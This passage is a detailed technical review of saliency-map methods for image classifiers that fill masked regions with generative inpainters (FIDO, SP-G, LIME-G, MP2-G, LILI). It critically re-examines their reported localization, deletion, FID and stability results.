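Three of the fills do not depend on which pixels are missing: the mean color of the training images, a copy of the photograph blurred with a radius of 10 pixels, and a random color with some noise. The other three depend on the visible pixels. The local average gives each missing pixel the mean color of the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window around it. The VAE fill comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a partly random code and then decodes it. Chang and colleagues used its average output because that worked better than random samples. The sixth fill is DeepFill with its released weights.

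The paper calls the local average, the VAE and DeepFill generative, although the local average is a simple rule with no trained model. Any advantage that all three share can't come from realistic content, but it may come from colors that match the surroundings.

The 2019 experiments also tested the fills themselves by removing random pixels from 1,000 images and recording the probability that ResNet assigned to the correct class after each fill. The probability was consistently higher with the VAE and DeepFill than with the other four fills. Because these two realistic fills lower the probability less, they should make preservation masks smaller.

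The first test of the maps used 1,971 images and measured the share of salient area outside the human-drawn object box. DeepFill's maps had the smallest share. The authors treat salient area outside the box as a sign of artifacts, which is reasonable for specks in an empty sky but unfairly penalizes maps that correctly include context.

The second test, on 1,533 random images that ResNet classified correctly, resembled the deletion metric but filled the removed pixels with DeepFill instead of gray. It measured how many pixels had to be replaced before the log-odds fell by a given percentage of the drop caused by replacing every pixel. FIDO with DeepFill needed the fewest pixels. It had an advantage because DeepFill was used both to make its maps and to score them, but the maps made with the VAE and the local average also needed fewer pixels than those made with the other three fills.

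This test included Fong and Vedaldi's older search, with the same penalty of 0.001 per pixel, which the paper calls equal footing. That is questionable, because the paper also reports that the older search needs about five times FIDO's penalty to produce similar-looking maps. An earlier draft, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Adaptive Dropout and Generative In-filling* (Chang, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2018), used the fivefold penalty with 763 images, and FIDO with DeepFill still came out ahead over most of the range. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of penalty.

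All six fills ran with the same penalty, but it affects each one differently. If a fill lowers the score wherever it is placed, each extra pixel kept restores more of the score, so the search keeps more pixels. The experiments therefore can't show whether a fill led the search to better pixels or just to fewer of them. Adjusting the penalty for each fill until all six sets of maps covered the same area would have helped.

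The largest test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table adds four references, including the network that Dabkowski and Gal trained to produce a mask in a single pass, with heuristic fills.

| Map or box | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean color | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random color | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
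| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Fixed central box | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Human-drawn box | 0% | 0.392 |

Lower is better in both columns. DeepFill, the most realistic fill, had the worst localization of the six and the best saliency metric. The saliency metric is a difference of logarithms, so DeepFill's lead of 0.857 over the mean color means that the salient box's area, divided by the class probability of the crop, was typically about 2.4 times as large with the mean color as with DeepFill.

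One reference, a box placed over the middle of every image regardless of its content, had a better saliency metric than every fill except DeepFill. It also had a lower localization error than every fill except the local average, whose error was 0.2 points lower. Another reference, Dabkowski and Gal's network, came fairly close to DeepFill on the saliency metric without using an inpainter, so a realistic fill is not the only way to get a good score.

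### Are human boxes the wrong yardstick?

Like Fong and Vedaldi, Chang and colleagues did not expect maps of minimal regions to match the human boxes. They put more weight on the saliency metric.

The table partly supports this. From the mean color down to the local average, both measures improve together. After that, the saliency metric keeps improving while localization gets worse. A likely explanation is that the salient box has to contain every salient pixel, so a single speck in a corner can stretch it across most of the image. Fills that match their surroundings produce fewer specks, so the boxes shrink toward the object. With DeepFill, they may become much smaller than the object, which would fit the finding that little of DeepFill's salient area lies outside the object box. The sizes of the salient boxes would show whether this is right, but the paper gives only the two scores.

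Another, less flattering explanation is that the cutoff for FIDO was fixed at 0.5, whereas the cutoff for the gradient-based methods it was compared with was tuned on held-out images. The best of those methods, Grad-CAM, had a localization error of 41.9%.

Agarwal and Nguyen reran FIDO with DeepFill and tuned its cutoff as well. According to the supplement, *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models* (2020), they kept the original learning rate, size penalty and 56 × 56 grid. On 2,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the localization error was 27.9%, compared with 29.35% for Fong and Vedaldi's blurred masks and about 39% for the whole image.

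These images were easier, as the lower error for the whole image shows, so 27.9% and 57.0% aren't directly comparable. The margin over the whole image is a fairer comparison, and it grew from 2.7 points to about 11. Compact maps are at some disadvantage when scored against large boxes, but the cutoff probably caused much of FIDO's bad result.

Tuning the cutoff also removes most of FIDO's lead over the older masks on the saliency metric. With the best cutoff for each method, Agarwal and Nguyen found scores of 0.107 for FIDO and 0.118 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, a gap of 0.01. Chang and colleagues compared the same methods on 1,000 images and found scores of −0.092 and 1.097, a gap of 1.19. The two papers used different images and cutoff rules, but their results together are weak support for a general advantage.

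Even the ranking of the fills on localization is unstable. On that set of 1,000 images, the error was 52.1% with DeepFill, better than the 53.3% with random color. The standard error at this sample size is about 1.6 points, so the gap between 52.1% and 57.0% is surprisingly large if the images were chosen at random. The saliency metric was more consistent, with DeepFill leading by a wide margin on both sets.

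### Which evidence changed

Averages like these don't show which parts of a photograph gained or lost importance, so the paper relies on examples. The most detailed is the goose photograph with parts of FIDO's map hidden by hand.

ResNet's probability for "goose" was 1.000 for the original photograph and 0.999 when only FIDO's map stayed visible. It fell to 0.945 without the head and to 0.347 without the body.

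This result suggests that ResNet relies mostly on the body, but it could also arise because DeepFill is better at adding a head to a body than a body to a head. Painting plain background over each part in turn would have helped to distinguish these explanations. For the same photograph, the region chosen by Dabkowski and Gal's network gave only 0.448, but that image also had a heuristic fill, so the lower score may be due more to the fill than to the region.

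The more interesting example is a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, in a net. FIDO's map included part of the net around the fish, but the map from Dabkowski and Gal's network did not. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses the net as context. If ImageNet's tench pictures often show freshly caught fish, relying on the net would be a real shortcut and useful to discover.

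The original photograph scored 0.233 for "tench". It scored 0.736 with FIDO's map and DeepFill's fill, and 0.075 with the other map and its heuristic fill. The map and the fill changed together here as well, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone. Nobody tested whether removing just the net lowered the score.

The rise from 0.233 to 0.736 is a reason for caution. A preservation search rewards any increase in the score, so it favors the image that the classifier scores highest for tench, which isn't necessarily one that it responds to as it does to the original. The rate-distortion objective of Heiß and colleagues would have penalized this increase. FIDO may have kept the net because ResNet associates nets with tench, because a visible net leads DeepFill to paint something nearby that raises the score, or because DeepFill replaces the net badly enough to lower the score.

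Even if the net matters, the map can't show whether the classifier responds to its texture, its color or the whole scene. In slides for a talk on FIDO, Chang and colleagues concede that parts of images make for crude explanations and suggest that higher-level properties might work better.

The maps reflect the classifier to some extent, not only which regions are hard for DeepFill to fill. The experiments used DeepFill to explain three networks (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) on the same photographs, all of which the networks classified correctly. For one bird, AlexNet's map favored the body, while the maps for VGG and ResNet favored the head. The inpainter was the same each time, and repeated runs with four random seeds gave similar maps, so the difference probably comes from the networks.

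### The same GAN in other mask methods

FIDO changed both the fill and the search, so Chang and colleagues also tried adding DeepFill to Fong and Vedaldi's search. That mask takes values between 0 and 1, and they had to round it at some threshold before DeepFill could use it. On 1,000 images, the outcome depended heavily on the threshold:

| Method | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
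| Older search, blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Older search, DeepFill, threshold 0.1 | 90.2% | 1.426 |
| Older search, DeepFill, threshold 0.3 | 79.1% | 0.535 |
| Older search, DeepFill, threshold 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.595 |
| Older search, DeepFill, threshold 0.5 | 63.1% | 1.103 |
| FIDO, blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| FIDO, DeepFill | 52.1% | −0.092 |

The paper describes the combination as brittle, and the maps were either too spread out or too sparse. Rounding is probably the cause. If a mask value moves from 0.45 to 0.35, the inpainter's input stays the same with a threshold of 0.5 but changes abruptly with a threshold of 0.4. Still, a threshold of 0.4 beat the older search with blur on both measures, so the GAN helped somewhat.

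Switching from the older search to FIDO, with blur as the fill in both, improved the saliency metric by 0.33. Replacing the blur with DeepFill improved it by another 0.86, so the fill accounts for most of the gain, at least when the search samples its masks. The 0.33 may not be due only to the change of search, because the paper describes the older method as a deletion search, while FIDO's maps come from preservation.

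An independent group got a much less favorable result with the same GAN. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a small network to produce masks from the internal activations of a ResNet-50. They trained it on both objectives at once: the kept part of the image had to preserve the class, and the rest had to leave the classifier as unsure as possible. They then added different fills and tested the masks on 50,000 labeled images that they had held back from the training set. With the classifier fixed, the results were:

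| Fill | Localization error | Saliency metric | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.1% | 0.04 | 37.8% |
| Blur | 36.2% | 0.08 | 36.5% |
| DeepFill | 39.4% | 0.11 | 42.4% |
| DFNet | 39.6% | −0.03 | 32.7% |

Filling with DeepFill instead of zeros made the masks larger and both scores slightly worse. Because the maps became less compact, the worse scores can't be explained by the penalty that compact maps incur when compared with human-drawn boxes. Stray specks can't explain them either, because Phang and colleagues drew each map's box around only the largest connected salient region.

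DFNet, another neural inpainter, produced a weaker version of FIDO's result, with smaller masks, a better saliency score and worse localization. But its saliency score improved by only 0.07, and a fixed box over the central half of every image scored −0.09 in the same test, better than any of these masks.

They also tried DeepFill with binary masks, the setup closest to FIDO. The fixed classifier's localization error rose again, to 42.9%. In a second set of runs, they kept training the classifier on masked images, and DeepFill did not improve localization there either. They point out that such a classifier learns to handle unnatural images, which leaves less for an inpainter to fix, but this can't explain the results with the fixed classifier.

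The two papers differ in too many ways to say exactly why DeepFill helped in one and not in the other. FIDO searches for a new mask for each image and is given the class to explain, while Phang and colleagues' network learns from many images and never receives the label. The shape of the holes used in training may also matter, since DFNet, unlike DeepFill, was trained on irregular holes, which are much closer to the shapes these masks produce.

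## Occlusion, LIME and deletion masks with a GAN fill: the 2020 experiments

Agarwal and Nguyen tested DeepFill in methods older than FIDO and presented the results at the 2020 Asian Conference on Computer Vision. In sliding-patch occlusion and LIME, they changed only the fill, from gray to DeepFill, and named the new versions SP-G and LIME-G. They also rebuilt a deletion search before adding DeepFill to it.

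The experiments used ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories. Each dataset had its own ResNet-50 classifier and its own DeepFill model. The test images were 2,000 random images from each dataset that its classifier labeled correctly. Switching to DeepFill v2 hardly changed the overall results.

DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 × 512 image on one graphics processor. At that speed, filling the 4,356 patches for an SP-G map would take almost 15 minutes, and filling the 1,000 copies for a LIME-G map would take a little over three. The images in these experiments were smaller, so the real times were probably shorter.

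In the freight car photograph, replacing the gray fill with DeepFill raised the probability from 0.391 to 0.840 when part of the car was covered, and from 0.003 to 0.898 when background superpixels were covered. The second change is clearly an improvement, because the car was still in view. The first is harder to judge, because DeepFill completed the car from its visible parts. This could make a part that the classifier relies on look unimportant, like the goose's head.

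### Painting behind a bird or around it

Agarwal and Nguyen argue that DeepFill is poorly suited to FIDO's preservation search and better suited to a deletion search. To compare the two, they drew 50 photographs from ImageNet's 52 bird classes and traced each bird with DeepLab, a segmentation network. They then used DeepFill to replace either the bird or the background. Replacing the bird gave realistic scenery with no bird in it, while replacing the background gave unnatural pictures with bits of feather and beak in the surroundings.

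When only the bird is visible, DeepFill is likely to paint feathers into the background, because its attention layer rebuilds missing patches from visible ones. Those feathers probably also raise the classifier's score for the bird. A preservation search could then keep less of the real bird, and its map would shrink because of feathers the fill had added.

The comparison was by eye, though, and it used outlines of whole birds. FIDO's own masks can keep some background, such as the net around the tench, which gives DeepFill more context for the fill. The paper also describes DeepFill's training objective as replacing an object with matching background. That overstates how well DeepFill suits the task, because it was also trained to restore objects. It removes a bird cleanly when the hole covers the whole bird, as a traced outline does but a small patch or a few superpixels often don't.

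A larger test measured how well different fills remove a bird. Agarwal and Nguyen traced 1,000 birds, filled each outline in four ways, and ran the results through Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. It classified the bird correctly in 92.3% of the original photographs, compared with 26.4% of those filled with blur, 13.3% with gray, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise.

The paper concludes that inpainting removes the evidence more effectively than common techniques, and that photographs with a blurred or gray object remain three times as recognizable as inpainted ones. The factor is three for blur but only 1.5 for gray. Noise, also a common technique, did better than the inpainter by this measure.

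Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better removal, however. A classifier can sometimes guess a bird from its habitat, so even a perfect removal would leave an unknown number of correct answers. The inpainter's 8.9% may come mostly from habitat, or partly from shadows and edges that the outline missed. Noise, like gray, leaves the bird's shape visible, so its 4.4% probably reflects how badly noise disrupts the classifier. The firmest result is that blur leaves much of the bird in the image.

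Agarwal and Nguyen also measured how much the altered photographs differed from the originals, reasoning that removing a bird should change a picture noticeably. They used MS-SSIM, which compares structure at several scales and is lower for less similar images. Blur scored 0.941, gray 0.731, inpainting 0.707 and noise 0.692. Noise again came first, so a low score doesn't mean that a fill is realistic.

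### Rebuilding the mask search

Simply swapping in the inpainter failed for Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which the 2020 paper calls MP, for meaningful perturbation. Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen tried it in *Removing input features via a generative model to explain their attributions* (2019), an earlier draft of the same work, using DeepFill and rounding the mask at 0.5 before each fill. The maps became less stable when the search's settings changed, with an average structural similarity between maps of the same image of 0.356, compared with 0.673 for blur. The 2020 paper also reports that the inpainter did not make the maps more accurate in preliminary tests, and attributes this to the penalties on mask size and roughness limiting the fill's influence.

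The draft also reports mask sizes from a deletion search, where theory predicts that a realistic fill enlarges the mask. The search altered 99.3% of the average ImageNet picture with blur and 40.2% with DeepFill, but these figures are poor evidence against the prediction. The blur mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel with a trace of blur probably counted as altered. The DeepFill mask is rounded at 0.5, which returns such pixels to their original state.

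The rebuilt search is called MP2. It drops the size penalty, the roughness penalty, the random shifts and the fixed count of 300 steps. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole image visible, so z = 1 in every cell of a 28 × 28 grid.
2. Compute how sensitive the class probability is to each cell.
3. Set the two most sensitive cells to z = 0, so that the fill replaces them.
4. Repeat until the probability reaches chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365.

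The grid has 784 cells, so the search needs at most 392 steps. The mask tends to stay small because it starts empty and stops growing as soon as possible, so there is no per-pixel penalty to tune. MP2 fills the chosen cells with blur, and MP2-G fills them with DeepFill.

The rule of changing two cells at a time comes from JSMA, an algorithm for making adversarial examples. This is slightly worrying because Fong and Vedaldi added penalties and shifts to stop masks from exploiting quirks of the network, and MP2 keeps only one of those protections, the coarse grid.

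The stopping rule also affects the two fills differently. Many photographs remain recognizable when the entire image is blurred; two of the paper's examples still score 0.871 and 0.929. On such images MP2 can never reach 0.001, so its mask spreads over the whole image, as it did for the freight car. With an inpainter, the score is also hard to bring down to 0.001, which is chance, because the surroundings alone often make the class more likely than that. The sizes of the MP2 and MP2-G masks would show which effect is larger, but the paper doesn't give them.

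### The scores

The table gives results for all eight methods, and lower is better in every column. SP is the gray sliding patch. The reference row uses a box around the whole image for localization and a random map for the other columns. Places365 labels whole scenes, so localization applies only to ImageNet.

| Method | Localization error | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency metric, ImageNet | Saliency metric, Places365 |
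|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.3774 | 1.1311 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.3122 | 1.1148 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.1191 | 0.9597 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.1159 | 0.9568 |
| MP | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | 0.1182 | 1.0413 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.0890 | 0.9331 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.0540 | 0.9156 |
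| FIDO, DeepFill | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 0.1071 | 0.9263 |
| Reference | 39.7% | 0.2083 | 0.2151 | 0.3294 | 1.117 |

SP-G, LIME-G and MP2-G beat SP, LIME and MP2 in every column. The results for DeepFill are more consistent than those Phang and colleagues found, but some of the differences are very small.

On the 2,000 images, filling with the inpainter reduced localization errors by a net 59 for the sliding patch, 30 for LIME and about 7 for MP2. The error rate fell by 5.32 points from MP to MP2-G, but 4.95 points came from the redesign of MP as MP2, which still used blur as the fill. The remaining 0.37 points, from replacing blur with the inpainter, could easily be chance.

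With gray fill, the sliding patch's maps located objects worse than a box around the whole image. SP-G, the version with generative fill, beats the box if the box's error is 39.7%, as the paper's table reports, but loses to it if the error is 38.56%, as the table's caption reports. Either way, SP-G locates objects about as well as the box, which doesn't depend on the image's content.

The redesign matters less on the deletion metric. On ImageNet it lowered the mask method's score by 0.012, and the inpainter lowered it by another 0.022. On the saliency metric, the two contributed about equally on ImageNet, while the redesign accounted for most of the improvement on Places365. Masks that spread over the whole image may explain why the inpainter helped so little with localization. The box around such a mask still counts as correct in about 60% of these photographs, so localization hardly penalizes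 it. The deletion metric does penalize such masks, because they give no order in which to remove the pixels.

The fill also affected the saliency metric far less than in FIDO's own tests. Going from MP2 to MP2-G lowered the score by 0.035 on ImageNet, so the box's area divided by the probability of the crop typically fell by less than 4%. For FIDO, that ratio was about 2.4 times as large with the mean color as with DeepFill. The effect may be smaller partly because Agarwal and Nguyen tuned a separate threshold for each method. A higher threshold can remove faint specks far from the object in a map.

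LIME-G's saliency scores are practically the same as LIME's. The paper suggests that both versions rank many of the same superpixels highest, which would give similar boxes.

### What the deletion scores test

In the paper's table, LIME-G has a lower, and therefore better, deletion score than MP2-G on both datasets, with 0.1171 against 0.1311 on ImageNet and 0.1582 against 0.1871 on Places365. This contradicts the paper's text, which says MP2-G had the best deletion score of all the methods. LIME-G may score better because it gives every superpixel its own weight, whereas MP2-G marks each cell as either in or out, which leaves little basis for ranking the pixels inside the mask.

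The test used Petsiuk and colleagues' code, which sets 1,792 pixels to gray at each step, so a whole image takes 28 steps. Even graying pixels in a random order scores 0.2083 on ImageNet. If the probability fell in a straight line from 0.9, that score would mean it reached zero before half the pixels were gray, when much of the object would still be visible. The gray therefore seems to cause much of the drop, and a map can score well by finding the places where gray lowers the probability most.

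Scoring with gray should favor maps made with gray, since they come from measuring what gray does. Yet SP-G scored 11% lower than SP on ImageNet, where lower is better, and LIME-G scored 14% lower than LIME. On Places365 the gaps were 24% and 18%, and the gray sliding patch did worse than a random map. These results are better evidence for inpainting than FIDO's pixel test, which used DeepFill both to make the maps and to score them. They show that the inpainted maps predict the effect of gray better than the gray-based maps do, but not that the highlighted pixels are the ones the classifier uses on an ordinary photograph.

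The paper also takes MP2-G's lead over FIDO as confirmation that deletion suits inpainters better than preservation. But MP2 with plain blur beat FIDO on all three ImageNet measures too, so the lead doesn't depend on combining deletion with an inpainter. MP2-G and FIDO also differ in their grids, their scores and how they limit mask size. Running MP2-G's search with a preservation objective would have been a fairer test. The evidence against preservation therefore still comes mainly from the 50 birds.

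### Why FIDO has two localization errors

Chang and colleagues found a localization error of 57.0% for FIDO with DeepFill. Agarwal and Nguyen found 27.9%, but they used different images and a tuned threshold.

A box around the whole image is correct only when the object box covers more than half of the image. This whole-image box failed on 59.7% of the 50,000 images in the first test and 39.7% of the 2,000 in the second. Large objects were therefore much more common in the second test, which makes that test easier for any method that draws big boxes.

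Agarwal and Nguyen kept only images that the classifier labeled correctly, but this can't explain the whole difference. ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Even if every image it got wrong had a small object, excluding those would lower the whole-image error only from 59.7% to about 47%. Cropping the photographs to a central square may have contributed, since a central object then fills more of the frame. The selection may also have been stricter. The 2019 draft used only photographs in which a detector found no more than one object, and the supplement, *Explaining an image classifier’s decisions using generative models*, still describes the FIDO runs as using those filtered sets.

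Agarwal and Nguyen also set the threshold differently, using a fraction of the map's highest value instead of FIDO's fixed cutoff of 0.5. They tried 20 fractions, from 0 to 0.95, on 1,000 separate images and used the fraction with the lowest error.

In the first test, FIDO made about 95% as many errors as the whole-image box. If that ratio held in the second test, FIDO's error would be about 38%, so the easier images account for roughly 19 of the 29 points between the two figures. The other 10 probably come mostly from the threshold. This is only an estimate, because the ratio may not be exactly the same for different sets of images.

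Agarwal and Nguyen write that FIDO did worse than most methods that don't use an inpainter. This is true of localization in Chang and colleagues' results, where FIDO had an untuned threshold and several of the other methods had tuned ones. In Agarwal and Nguyen's own table, FIDO locates objects better than SP and MP, and about as well as LIME.

### How gray distorts the maps

The paper also examines why the inpainted maps score better. In a photograph of a nail, the probability of "nail" starts to fall while a 53 × 53 gray patch is still well away from the nail, so the map shows a large blob around it. When DeepFill fills the patch instead, the probability stays fairly steady until the patch covers the nail.

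Averaged over 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, a gray patch outside the object box also changed the probability more than an inpainted patch did, by 0.09 compared with 0.04. Most of the difference is probably because gray lowers the probability wherever it is placed, as it did over the water in the goose example. The 0.04 change from inpainting could mean that the classifier really uses context, or it could come from flaws in DeepFill's painting.

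These figures cover only patches outside the box. Inside it, the inpainter can restore what the patch covers and so also reduce drops that ought to be large. In the photographs where SP-G localized worst relative to SP, Agarwal and Nguyen noticed that the map highlighted a few distinctive features instead of the whole object. The classifier may rely on those features, or they may just be the parts that DeepFill can't redraw.

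When LIME filled the masked regions with gray, the classifier labeled about a fifth of the copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a mushroom, while the labels for LIME-G's copies were spread almost evenly over many classes. That one-fifth share might be different for typical photographs, because the 200 used for this count weren't a random sample. According to the supplement, they were 100 photographs for which DeepFill made LIME's maps more stable and 100 for which it made them less stable.

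The choice of fill changed the maps for a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog. When superpixels were filled with gray, the classifier labeled four of five copies "paper towel", and the probability of "kuvasz" was close to zero whichever superpixels were missing. When DeepFill filled the same superpixels, the probability often stayed high unless the dog's eye was removed. LIME-G highlighted the eye in all five runs, while LIME's five maps looked random.

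### Stability

Agarwal and Nguyen then tested how much the maps change when a setting changes or the method is run again. They used 1,000 images from each collection, made several maps per image and compared the maps in pairs. They varied the sliding patch's width from 5 to 53 pixels and used MP2 grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells a side. For LIME they kept the settings fixed and drew five random batches of 500 copies, first with 50 superpixels and then with 150.

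The table shows the ImageNet results. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical. Structural similarity compares local patterns, edge correlation compares edge directions, and rank correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels.

| Method | Structural similarity | Edge correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| SP-G | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.573 |
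| LIME-G, 50 superpixels | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.163 | 0.708 | 0.155 |
| LIME-G, 150 superpixels | 0.371 | 0.776 | 0.379 |
| MP2 | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.522 |
| MP2-G | 0.479 | 0.569 | 0.698 |

LIME-G was more stable than LIME on every measure. Its advantage in structural similarity rose from 0.094 to 0.208 with 150 superpixels. In that setting, LIME estimates 150 weights from only 500 copies, so copies that all score near zero harm the estimates most.

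For the sliding patch, DeepFill improved two measures but lowered the rank correlation from 0.404 to 0.317. This drop is real, since averages over 1,000 images are accurate to about 0.01, though the paper calls the two versions on par here because scores vary a lot between images. The drop on Places365 was even larger, from 0.452 to 0.332. The correlation probably fell because inpainted patches away from the object barely change the probability, so the order of those pixels is mostly noise.

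These results may apply mainly to simple photographs. The SP and LIME figures match those in Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 draft to three decimal places, and that draft took its images from the filtered sets. Stability also doesn't measure accuracy, since a method that highlighted the same central area in every image would score a perfect 1.

LIME-G's gains were largest for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. For birds and medium-sized objects, gray was often the more stable fill. In the supplement's examples of this, LIME-G's copies kept a high probability for the correct class whichever superpixels were missing, so the linear model had hardly any variation to fit. Gray causes the opposite problem, with every copy's probability near zero, which also leaves hardly any variation. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that inpainters conditioned on the class would improve the results. These might produce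 more realistic birds, but an inpainter conditioned on the bird class would probably also restore the missing parts more reliably, which would leave LIME-G with even less variation.

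## LIME with a newer inpainter: the 2026 comparison

In July 2026, eight years after DeepFill appeared, Lindl and colleagues used a newer inpainter, LaMa, to fill masked regions in LIME. Their method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), keeps LIME's segmentation, random sampling and linear model, and changes only the fill. They compared it with LIME's default fill, the mean color of each superpixel, and with their own reimplementation of LIME-G, the 2020 version of LIME that uses DeepFill. All three methods explained the top prediction of Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs.

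### Object pixels left at the edge

In one photograph, the mask covers three rose hips almost completely. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, tends to leave a few pixels of an object outside the superpixel that contains the rest. LaMa uses those pixels to paint the rose hips back, so the object that was meant to be removed is still in the picture.

At least one inpainter besides LaMa does this. *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, an earlier project report by LILI co-author Chaves, tests several inpainters on a photograph of a lion. DeepFill v2 redrew the lion instead of erasing it, and filled parts of it with the pattern of a nearby tree. Chaves chose a different GAN, DeepGIN, which erased the masked parts but left blurry areas.

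LILI addresses this by enlarging the hole. Before any sampling, it widens each superpixel once by adding every pixel within m pixels of its outline. The hole in each copy is the union of the widened superpixels that are switched off. With m = 8, the rose hips disappear and the classifier's confidence drops sharply.

However, the widened regions overlap their neighbors. When one superpixel is off, the inpainter also fills a strip of the next one, but the linear model's input still marks that neighbor as fully visible. Some of the neighbor's importance can then be added to the weight of the superpixel that is off.

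The strips cover a sizeable part of the visible superpixels. Chaves found that quickshift produced an average of 66 superpixels in images of 299 × 299 pixels. If these were equal squares, each would be about 37 pixels wide. With half of them switched off at random, widening the mask by 3 pixels would hide about 16% of the area meant to stay visible, and widening it by 8 pixels would hide about 41%. Real superpixels have longer, more ragged outlines, so the shares are probably higher.

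Widening also does little when a whole piece of the object remains visible. LIME switches off each superpixel with probability one half, so an object made of one superpixel is hidden in half of the copies, but an object made of five is completely hidden in only one copy in 32. In most of the others, much of the object stays visible for LaMa to fill from. Widening therefore suits small objects, such as the rose hips or the adhesive bandage for which all eight single-color fills failed. LILI ranked the bandage first, and the reimplemented LIME-G did not. But Chaves's version of LIME with DeepGIN had also explained the bandage well, without widening.

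### How realistic the filled copies are

Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It runs two sets of images through an Inception network and records 2,048 activations per image from a late layer. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and computes

FID = ‖μ − μ'‖² + tr(Σ + Σ' − 2(ΣΣ')^½)

Here μ and μ' are the average activations of the two sets, and Σ and Σ' are their covariance matrices, which describe how the activations vary together. The formula gives zero for identical distributions. With a single activation, it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

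The 2026 comparison used 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 filled copies, five per photograph, to measure how realistic the fills were. Lower scores are better. LILI's copies scored 6.7, LIME's mean-color copies 30.5 and LIME-G's copies 56.5. By this measure, the older GAN fill used in LIME-G was less realistic than plain color.

LILI's low FID should be interpreted with care because the reference images are the photographs from which the copies were made. An inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would score close to zero but be useless for removing objects. LaMa tends to redraw rose hips, which therefore improves its FID. The score does show that Inception's late layers respond to LaMa's copies much as they do to real photographs, which is the goal of avoiding out-of-distribution images.

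DeepFill's high score is more troubling for the earlier literature, which used it assuming that its fills look natural to a classifier. However, Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with gray, which may be much worse than mean color. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) used a classifier's internal features to measure the distance between filled photographs of faces and the classifier's training images. Real photographs scored 413, copies filled by a diffusion inpainter 418, mean color 423, blur 496, gray 611 and black 717. Pictures from an unrelated dataset scored 640, only slightly farther away than gray. The images were only 64 pixels wide and the segments about ten pixels wide, so filling with mean color changed little. The gap between mean color and inpainting would probably be larger on full-size photographs.

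It is therefore quite possible that DeepFill improved on gray in 2020 but would not have improved on mean color. Chaves had already suspected that the comparison favored LIME-G, because filling nearly rectangular superpixels with gray produces images that look like jigsaw puzzles.

The reimplementation could also explain part of DeepFill's result. In LIME, DeepFill's FID was 8.4 times LaMa's. When Suvorov and colleagues tested the newer DeepFill v2, its FID was only 2.4 times LaMa's on wide holes and 1.7 times on holes taken from segmentations. Yu and colleagues trained the original DeepFill on rectangular holes, which match the blocky superpixels of 2020 fairly well but quickshift's ragged ones poorly. Chaves had rejected the original DeepFill for this reason, yet the 2026 LIME-G uses a port of it.

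The port's documentation, *generative inpainting pytorch*, lists two sets of weights: one retrained on ImageNet and one converted from the original release. Lindl and colleagues don't specify which they used. Measuring the FID of the original LIME-G, with its own superpixels and weights, would show how much of the problem comes from DeepFill. For now, the FID of 56.5 is good evidence against this combination but weaker evidence against the 2020 results.

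### A small gain on the saliency metric

Lindl and colleagues measured explanation quality with the saliency metric on 100 random images. The table gives the mean scores, and lower is better. Plain LIME, which has no widening, scored −1.625.

| Pixels added around each superpixel | LILI | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.766 | −1.637 |
| 3 | −1.816 | −1.699 |
| 5 | −1.733 | −1.647 |
| 8 | −1.692 | −1.744 |

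LILI's best score is 0.19 better than LIME's, which means that the salient box's area divided by the crop's class probability was typically about 17% smaller. Most of this improvement came from LaMa, which scored 0.14 better than LIME with no mask widening. Widening the mask by 3 pixels added another 0.05, but widening it by 8, the amount that removed the rose hips, gave LILI its worst score.

These differences are small compared with the variation between images. The middle half of the images spanned 1.07 points for LILI at 3 pixels and 1.12 for LIME, which implies a standard error of at least 0.08 for each mean. All methods explained the same images, so a paired test might still find a clear difference between LILI and LIME, but the paper reports no significance test. The gap of 0.07 between the best LILI and the best LIME-G is much less convincing. LIME-G's scores rise and fall with no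 obvious pattern as the masks widen, which suggests that a good part of the variation in the table is noise.

The choice of settings also slightly favors the inpainters. LILI and LIME-G were each tried at four widths, and the best width for each was picked on the same 100 images used for scoring.

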